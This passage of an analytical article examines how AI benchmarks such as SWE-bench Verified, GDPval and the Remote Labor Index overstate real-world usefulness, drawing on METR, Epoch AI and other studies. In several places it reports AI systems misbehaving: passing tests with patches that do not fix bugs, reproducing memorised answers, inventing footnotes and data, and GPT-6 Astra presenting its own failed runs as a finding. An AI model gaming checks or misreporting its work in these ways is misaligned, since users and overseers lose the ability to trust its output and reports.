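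These percentages refer to a sample of difficult tasks and amount to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 and every other task were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would have almost reached it. Others put the ceiling higher. SWE-bench's creators place it between 87% and 95%, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty.

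GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen the answers. In one task, the hidden tests required a new parameter that the issue did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model named the parameter and roughly which release of Django had introduced it.

To check for leakage more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solutions and had it question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the human fix or specific wording from the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on, and stopped reporting them. The evidence for leakage is good, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many points it added to scores, and nobody has measured the net effect of leakage and bad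 tests. The conclusion that further gains reflect no meaningful improvement in real-world skill therefore goes beyond the evidence.

A score also depends on the harness. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, switched to a much better harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and the same models scored significantly higher. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

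OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

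Some of these tests were too lenient, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Lenient tests cannot account for all of the suspicious passes. If 34.1% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of all tasks, the broken tasks it passed make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Even if these include all of the 9.4% with lenient tests, at least five percentage points come from tasks with some other main fault. To pass those, the model must have either guessed requirements it wasn't given or seen the answers.

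OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to the source of the tasks. Maintainers and contributors often decide what a fix should do in a long exchange of comments, and they never meant the issue, the tests and the final code to form a self-contained exam question. Writing new tasks specifically for testing would help, but it would not show whether a project's maintainers would want the resulting code.

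### Maintainers review the patches

In March 2026 METR put that question to four active maintainers. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 existing AI patches on GitHub, written by the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They either approved each patch or asked for changes and gave a reason. Nearly all of these patches had passed the automatic tests. METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed the tests.

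Reviewers disagree with one another, so a rejection may reflect taste. To account for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

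Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models passed the tests on about 56 of every 100 tasks, and the maintainers would have merged about 21 of those 56 patches, or about 31 after the adjustment. METR puts the average gap between the two adjusted scores at 24.2 percentage points.

The result is fairly robust. METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Redoing the division with those figures gives a gap of about 17 to 30 points. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and scores were still about half as high as under the automatic tests.

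OpenAI's audit raises a more serious doubt, because it suggests that the automatic tests reject many correct patches. METR checked only 31 failed patches, not picked at random, and found a wrongly rejected patch for just one of 27 issues. Suppose OpenAI is right that 16% of tasks are faulty, that the models wrote a working patch for every one of these tasks but the tests rejected it, and that maintainers would have merged these patches as often as the others. The adjusted approval rate would then rise by about nine points, leaving a gap of around 15 points. These assumptions are generous to the models, so strict tests probably reject some good patches but do not explain the whole gap.

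Maintainers rejected some patches because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the bug but broke something else, and some did not fix the bug at all, even though they passed every test. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also complained more often that the core function of its patches did not work. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

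This means two models with nearly equal test scores can differ in how useful their patches are. It also suggests that the benchmark didn't measure part of the progress between these models, since tidier code doesn't raise the score.

The evidence that the benchmark also exaggerated the speed of progress is much weaker. Across all five models, adjusted approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the estimate is not significant at the 5% level and varies widely with the choice of data.

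| Sample | Average gap (points) | Yearly gain under maintainer review, relative to tests (points) | Standard error of the yearly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 slower | 5.5 |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 | 4.1 slower | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | 12.1 faster | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 slower | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 slower | 10.5 |

The gap appears in every row, while the difference in yearly gains shrinks to almost nothing in one and reverses in another. METR calls its own evidence on the trend weak. (The choice of marker also matters for METR's time-horizon measure, which puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 50 minutes under the tests and 8 minutes under maintainer review.)

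METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors can revise their pull requests after review, and the human patches in the comparison had presumably been revised this way. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems with style and project standards. But the study also favoured the AI patches in some ways, because METR removed leftover debugging files and told maintainers to overlook missing tests. The study therefore compares test results with maintainers' reviews of the same first attempts, and does not compare AI programmers with human ones.

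The newest model METR studied dates from September 2025, and today's models are much stronger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update, which covers its own researchers' work, estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. These are a company's estimates about its own products, and the tasks are longer than most in SWE-bench Verified. Still, they suggest that a large gap between benchmark scores of 80% or more and success on real work persisted in newer models, even as the success rate doubled.

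### Does AI make developers faster?

A model can write many acceptable patches and still save developers no time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bug takes a developer 60 minutes to fix by hand. Asking an AI for a patch and checking it takes 15 minutes, and if the patch is unusable, the developer fixes the bug by hand. If half the patches are usable, the average time is 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, a saving of a quarter. If only a quarter are usable, the average is 15 + 0.75 × 60 = 60 minutes, which saves no time. A benchmark that passes twice as many patches as a maintainer would accept could therefore predict a large saving when there is none.

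METR had encountered this problem the year before. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed the tasks before each one was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included any revisions after review.

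Developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, while economics experts predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

At the time, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by METR's count. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They also said it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' expertise also contributed to the slowdown, since they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. A benchmark that scores an AI working alone doesn't measure how fast the developer using it would have worked without it.

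An earlier experiment found a 56% speedup, but its task was to build a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues argue that this is unrepresentative of most development work and similar to what a model would have seen many times in training. Productivity experiments, like benchmarks, can make a tool look better than it is in practice if they use a convenient task.

The 19% figure is now out of date. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

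METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

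*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's re-analysis (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation. The speedup was 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. Both figures cover only tasks that developers were willing to submit, so they cannot show how large the effect was on the tasks they withheld. Together, the two trials make it likely that AI went from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up within about a year, but they give little idea of how large the speedup is now.

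### More code, few extra releases

Studies of whole companies and of GitHub avoid the problem of volunteers withholding tasks, but they lack random assignment. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes what is probably an earlier version of the same research, covering over 100,000 GitHub developers. With agents that edit code alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

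The steep drop from lines of code to pull requests partly reflects that lines are a bad measure. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines for each hour of expected work when they could use AI, but took longer to finish. A study that counted only lines would have reported a productivity gain.

Another likely cause of the smaller rise in releases is that writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 30 spent writing code and 70 on planning, reviewing, testing and approval. If AI doubles the speed of writing, the release takes 85 hours, and the team can produce about 18% more. Even if writing took no time, output would rise by only 43%. A benchmark could therefore measure coding ability perfectly and still predict releases poorly.

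Harvard researchers Chen and Stratton looked for such bottlenecks in records from more than 700 software companies, covering 2021 to March 2026. According to the summary in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23% after companies introduced coding agents. The rate at which teams completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly, nor did the size or complexity of those items. Pull requests took 49% longer to merge, and the share of employees who reviewed code grew by 14%.

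A longer queue could simply mean that reviewers have more code to read. But the share of pull requests in which reviewers demanded changes also nearly doubled, and comments per request rose by 35%. More volume alone would not obviously have that effect. A more natural explanation is that a larger share of the code was not ready to merge, which is what METR's maintainers had found in patches that passed their tests. Some of the review bottleneck is therefore probably a consequence of the same flaws that the benchmark fails to mark down, and the two explanations overlap. (Companies did not adopt agents at random, so other changes at the same time may also have played a part.)

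Limited use of agents also explains part of the modest total. About 95% of the companies had introduced coding agents, yet agents created only 10.8% of pull requests as of March 2026. If agents do a small share of the work, even a large advantage on that share has a limited effect on a company's output. Benchmarks of ability cannot measure how much of their work people choose to give to agents.

Only METR's merge study isolates the effect of how patches are graded, because it keeps the tasks and patches the same and changes the judge. Its results suggest that SWE-bench Verified made the models of 2024 and 2025 look roughly twice as good at producing acceptable first drafts as they were. Much of the gap between a 180% rise in coding activity and a 30% rise in releases probably comes from review, approval and other work that a bug-fixing benchmark isn't meant to measure, so the benchmark shouldn't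 be blamed for all of it.

Coding agents may achieve more in some settings than flat completion rates at ordinary companies suggest. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development. An AI laboratory may have fewer approvals to wait for than an ordinary company, and more experiments that benefit directly from extra code. However, part of the evidence is faster progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so some of the uncertainty about what those scores mean also applies to this evidence.

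## Paid office work: why similar-sounding tests give very different scores

Most office work has no equivalent of a software project's automatic tests, so anyone building an office benchmark must decide what information the AI receives, what it must hand in and who judges the result. These decisions can change the score greatly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three benchmarks of economically valuable work outside coding. In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

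Different models set some of those records, but the gap also appears within a single model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 78.6% on GDPval's public tasks and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. A manager who saw only one of these scores might expect the model to do most office work or might not bother to try it, depending on which score it was.

### GDPval: documents compared with a professional's

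*GDPval*, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including software developers and editors, that together earn about $3 trillion a year. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues chose them from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, taking the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, about five per sector. GPT-4o labelled each of an occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital.

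Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price list and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and about five people reviewed each one before OpenAI accepted it.

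For 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, another expert in the same occupation compares the AI's work with the human's without knowing which is which. The expert usually takes over an hour to pick the better one or declare a tie. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons.

The headline rate counts ties as well as wins, so an AI that matched experts would score somewhat above 50%. If 14% of comparisons were ties, for example, each side would win 43%, and the AI would score 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore still short of parity with experts. GPT-5.2 Pro, which held the record in February 2026, was well past it, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had 50% wins and 21% ties, so counting only wins would cut its score from 71% to 50%.

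The rate does not show how serious the losses are. Models most often lost because they did not fully follow the instructions, but all of them sometimes invented data or miscalculated. A badly laid-out slide and a wrong price each count as one loss, although only the wrong price might cost a client money.

GDPval's score is also closer to an average over kinds of job than an average over dollars of output, despite its name. Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose the occupations, but each occupation contributes five graded tasks, regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn.

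The experts' judgements are fairly noisy. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and some graders could probably guess which work came from an AI, since work by OpenAI's models often contained long dashes and Grok's occasionally included its name. But the most important limits that Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge concern the tasks, which exclude work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The AI gets one attempt at a precisely specified request, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. When the team removed some context from the prompts, performance fell.

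Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported a similar pattern across occupations in the first GDPval results. Models did well on projects whose whole context fits in a prompt, and appeared weaker in jobs that depend on long relationships or on inferring what a client wants but hasn't said. GDPval gives only indirect evidence of this weakness, because its tasks include no relationships and no client to question.

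### The Remote Labor Index: work a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of jobs that somebody has already paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected past projects from experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and paid them an average of $41 per sample. They gathered 550 projects and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some much longer projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

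Reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which it passes, by majority vote of three reviewers. Mazeika (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, a paper with 46 co-authors, reported a best rate of 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (An earlier version of the result, in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, was 16.1%.)

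These rates correspond to 6 and 38 of the 240 projects. Scale AI publishes no confidence intervals, but a standard calculation gives an interval of roughly 12% to 21% for the 15.8% score, so chance cannot explain the rise. Differences lower down the leaderboard could easily be due to chance, since a single project separates a score of 2.1% from one of 2.5%.

The rise reflects changes in the test set-up as well as better models. In the first round, agents had a one-hour limit, a budget of $30 per project and little relevant software. In the latest round, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. The Center gives no score for an older model in the new set-up, so it is unknown how many of the 13 points came from the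 models alone. Claude Opus 4.5 already had the benefit of an earlier round of improvements to the software and time limit, but still scored only about 4%. More time and software alone are therefore unlikely to have produced most of the rise, but how much the critic contributed remains unknown.

Scale AI also reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. The higher figure is weak evidence that reviewers recognise the same good work, because nearly all the early work failed. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects without looking at them would agree about 95% of the time. As part of its effort to check the quality of benchmarks, Epoch AI gives the *Remote Labor Index* the verdict "Not enough info".

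A perfect score may also be the wrong standard. When METR mixed already-merged human patches into its review of AI code, maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches. A second competent freelancer would presumably also lose some comparisons with the first. The leaderboard lists only AI agents, so it has no such human score to compare with 15.8%.

### Tests in which the agent has to find the facts

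GDPval and the RLI give the agent the material it needs, apart from what it can find on the web. Several newer tests make the agent search for that material. Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with the relevant files kept in folders that also contain duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. In one task, the model has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains material on privacy laws elsewhere. Brand and Burnham point out that Mercor used language models to make the tasks harder, so the low scores partly reflect how Mercor selected the tasks.

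AA-Briefcase, which the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis introduced in June 2026, reports how often a model's work meets every criterion for a task. The leading model's work did so on 3% of tasks. Later results use a rating instead. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1,662 for Fable 5.1 and 1,562 for GPT-6 Astra. If these work like chess ratings, a judge would prefer Fable 5.1's work to GPT-6 Astra's about 64% of the time. The ratings alone don't show how often either model's work is good enough to use.

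SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, announced GDPx on 2 November 2026 as a replacement for GDPval. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software. Start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks and, like Mercor, could profit from evidence that models need more training. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task that simulates a private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files. SemiAnalysis argues that this is closer to a real job than GDPval, where the prompts supply those facts.

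Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on GDPx, with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
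| Work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Freelance projects, mostly design, video, audio and 3D | Banking, consulting and law | 11 fields from chip design to law |
| Information | Supplied, or on the web | Supplied | Scattered among irrelevant files | Scattered, in thousands of files for finance |
| Length | 7 hours for an expert, on average | 29 hours for a freelancer, on average | 2 hours for an expert, on average | Up to 8 hours for the agent |
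| Typical output | Office documents | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Text answers (about 90%) | Varies by field |
| Marking | Experts choose between AI and human work; ties count | Experts decide whether AI work is at least as good as the human's | An AI judge checks a rubric | Pass or fail, averaged over three attempts |
| Top score | 74% (Feb 2026) | 4% (Feb 2026), 15.8% (July 2026) | 30% (Feb 2026) | 12% (Nov 2026) |

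### How each choice moves the score

Project length does not explain much of the gap between these tests, even though the RLI has low scores and its projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's on average. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI's projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. APEX-Agents also has lower scores than GDPval, despite having much shorter tasks. Length might still matter between two projects that are otherwise alike.

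The kind of work tested better explains the difference in scores. The RLI includes only projects whose results a reviewer could judge by looking or listening, so it is heavy in multimedia work. Fable 5's attempts included a ring design that was much improved but had unprofessional prongs, and an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. When the RLI launched, the few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The failures that Scale AI describes include truncated videos, corrupt files and a house whose design changed from one 3D view to the next. These are real failures at paid work, but they are weak evidence about whether a model can prepare a quote or a legal memo.

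Some failures also come from the tools. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the agents' Linux desktops, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes. In an earlier set-up, agents made videos with a separate Google model that had trouble rendering text, so their scores reflected that model's weaknesses as well as their own.

The effect of scattered information is harder to isolate. APEX-Agents and GDPval differ in how scattered the information is, but APEX-Agents also uses tasks chosen for their difficulty, gives the agent no web access and marks the work differently. The best direct evidence is a GDPval experiment that reduced the context but kept the rest of the task the same. It suggests that supplying the facts makes the work easier, though it tested missing instructions rather than a search through thousands of files. Even GDPx leaves out most of what Barres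 and colleagues call organisational difficulty if an agent never needs a colleague's approval or cooperation.

All-or-nothing marking can give fairly good work a score close to zero. Suppose a report must meet 20 criteria and a model has an 84% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. With partial credit, it scores 84% on average. If the report has to meet all 20, it scores 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, the same as the leader on AA-Briefcase. Raising the chance for each criterion to 95% would add 11 points to the partial-credit score but raise the all-or-nothing score from 3% to 36%. The same improvement can look like slow progress or a breakthrough, depending on the marking. In practice, a report that misses one criterion often misses several, so a model that scores 3% on AA-Briefcase could meet well below 84% of the criteria on average.

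The right kind of marking depends on whether someone will check the work afterwards. If a person will check and correct a draft, partial credit gives some idea of how much correcting it needs. If nobody will check it, one wrong figure can make the whole document worthless. Some legal tests use strict marking. On Harvey LAB-AA, one serious factual mistake, such as a made-up source, reduces the main score for a piece of work to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

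Requiring a model to succeed repeatedly has a similar effect. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet test on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it missed the remaining questions every time, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once. Someone who plans to run the same analysis every week needs the stricter figure.

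Replacing the human grader with an AI judge can double or triple a score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI, adjusted it until its average matched the human verdicts on older models, and then tried it on newer ones.

| Model | Human reviewers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge put the models in roughly the right order but greatly overstated how much work they could do. To check a 3D model properly, a judge has to open it in the right program and inspect it, which current agents do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it supplied was crude and untextured. A judge that looked only at the picture would pass the work. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate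 between two humans, but that comparison used 2025 models. The RLI result suggests that a judge can go wrong on newer models even after it has matched people on older ones.

Instructions and safety restrictions also affect scores. On GDPval, telling GPT-5 to check its work and letting it choose the best of four attempts raised its win rate by about five points. The prompt included an instruction to inspect rendered images of its documents, and this removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. On GDPx, safety filters blocked some work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of third. Counting blocked tasks as failures makes sense for a buyer judging the product as it stands, but not for someone judging what the underlying model could do.

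The method of averaging also affects the GDPx result somewhat. All 11 fields count equally, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in law and finance, so it must have averaged about 14.7% across the other nine. When every model scores zero, the work may be beyond them, but faulty tasks or overly strict marking would produce the same result. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks at the first attempt. Still, a single new benchmark is not enough to show that AI cannot do legal work, particularly when models pass some assignments on Harvey's test, which supplies a detailed brief.

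Weighting projects by dollar value would have made the RLI's first result even lower. According to Scale AI, the best agent at launch completed projects worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991. That is 1.2% of the value, about half the agent's 2.5% automation rate. But the agent completed only six projects, so success on one expensive project would have changed the 1.2% figure considerably.

### New tasks for GDPval

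OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for GDPval's 220 graded tasks and provided access to an automatic grader. This makes the benchmark easy for others to use, but also lets developers practise on it. A developer can train a model on these tasks or similar ones and reward the style of work that graders prefer, although GDPval, unlike SWE-bench Verified, has no fixed answer key to memorise.

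Mercor has extended the benchmark with held-out tasks and lists both scores for five models.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

All five scores fall, and Fable 5 moves from last place to first. Only 1.5 points separated the other four on the public tasks, so their order there means little, but Fable 5 was about six points behind the nearest of them.

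Tuning to the public tasks could produce this pattern if the developers of the other four models had done it more, or more successfully. Harder new tasks would also lower everyone's scores, but if they were hard in the same way as the old ones, the models would probably stay in roughly the same order. To explain Fable 5's rise without tuning, the new tasks would have to require something it is particularly good at, such as longer or less tidy work. Mercor does not say on its results page how the new tasks compare in difficulty with the old ones, and it sells data that could help developers do better on them.

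The public tasks may also have become easier with age. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of them are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much simpler once the period is over and others have written about it. This could account for a few points at most, and it would help any model that can search the web.

The RLI slightly supports Mercor's ordering. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many of its projects as Opus 4.8, and it also ranks above Opus 4.8 on Mercor's version but below it on the public tasks. However, this is only one pair of models, and Fable 5 had three times the budget. A better test would be to run models from before September 2025 on both sets, since they cannot have trained on the public GDPval tasks. If their scores also fell by 20 points, the new tasks would simply be harder. If their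 scores hardly fell, tuning would be the more likely explanation. Until someone publishes such a comparison, both explanations remain plausible, and the public scores are a poor guide to which of today's models does office work best.

OpenAI has developed an internal successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on the new test than the previous model did. Because the tasks are private, developers should be less likely to tune models to them by accident, but outsiders cannot check whether the tasks resemble the work they are supposed to represent.

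### Expert-level scores without a matching economic effect

If AI work is as good as an expert's in more than half of comparisons, it ought to save a great deal of time. An average GDPval task takes seven hours. Suppose an expert spends one hour checking the AI's version, about as long as the graders needed, and redoes the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. With a success rate of 47.6%, the average time would be 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours, a third less than without the AI. The AI would save time whenever its success rate exceeded one in seven. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed similar arrangements and also found they could save time and money.

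Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval by February 2026, yet AI's economic impact remained muted. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, concludes that GDPval falls short as a leading indicator of automation. He thinks it shares this problem with most benchmarks because their makers need tests they can run quickly and often, which limits them to clean, closed-ended tasks and leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary work.

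The reply is that useful technologies spread slowly, as Patwardhan and colleagues had argued when they introduced GDPval. Electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because laws, habits and procedures had to change too. On this view, a benchmark measures what AI could do, and economic statistics should lag behind it. The timing supports the reply in this case. Ho was writing about eight weeks after GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, which is hardly long enough for companies to reorganise around a new model, even if it could do everything GDPval suggests.

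High scores with little economic effect could result from either an unrepresentative test or slow adoption. One way to tell which is to try an AI on the real work of someone already willing to use it. Ho did this with three tasks from his own organisation, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

In the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. It produced a working site, but its predictions differed greatly from the original's and some features were missing. Ho then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from data he supplied, and gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small errors that he preferred to start again. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and its newsletter, tedious work that takes him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied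 the main text into the newsletter but invented the footnotes.

None of the three results was usable, and slow adoption cannot explain that. The article task also shows how the calculation above can go wrong. Checking took much longer than one quick look, because Ho had to read the drafts, write comments and check the revisions before he could reject the work. But three tasks are a tiny sample, and Ho chose work that he thought would be difficult. He was also the only judge, and he knew which work was the AI's. He acknowledged that he could have got better results with more effort, and he thought there was at least an even chance for each task that AI would be able to do it by early 2029.

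Epoch has since expanded the trial to 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been unusable. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information.

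Hong and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the small economic effect. If an AI scores 65%, a person must still find and fix every mistake, and the AI can take over the work only once its output meets the full standard. This condition is too strict for tasks where a rough draft saves time, but it fits Ho's experience with his article. It also means the economic effect could arrive fairly suddenly, as models become good enough at many tasks at once.

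One such change has already affected the trial. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right at the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its own work. Removing the task makes sense for finding out what AI still cannot do, but it lowers the average score. As with ARC-AGI, a test that drops tasks once machines can do them will understate how much they can do overall. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again reported that none of six models met the employee standard, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

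The trials make it unlikely that slow adoption is the whole explanation, at least at a research organisation like Epoch, but adoption may still matter. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. More use does not automatically raise earnings, because poor AI-generated work can waste other people's time. In a 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, 40% of 1,150 US workers said they had received such work in the previous month. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports the survey's estimate that this costs an organisation of 10,000 people $9 million a year. The estimate relies on workers' memories and does not count the time AI saved elsewhere.

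If slow adoption were the main cause, the companies that use AI most should be the first to produce and earn more. Chen and Stratton's study of software companies comes closest to testing this. Completion rates at those companies stayed flat, but that does not settle the question, because nearly all of them had adopted coding agents yet still did most of their work without them.

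## Medical advice: exam questions and real patients

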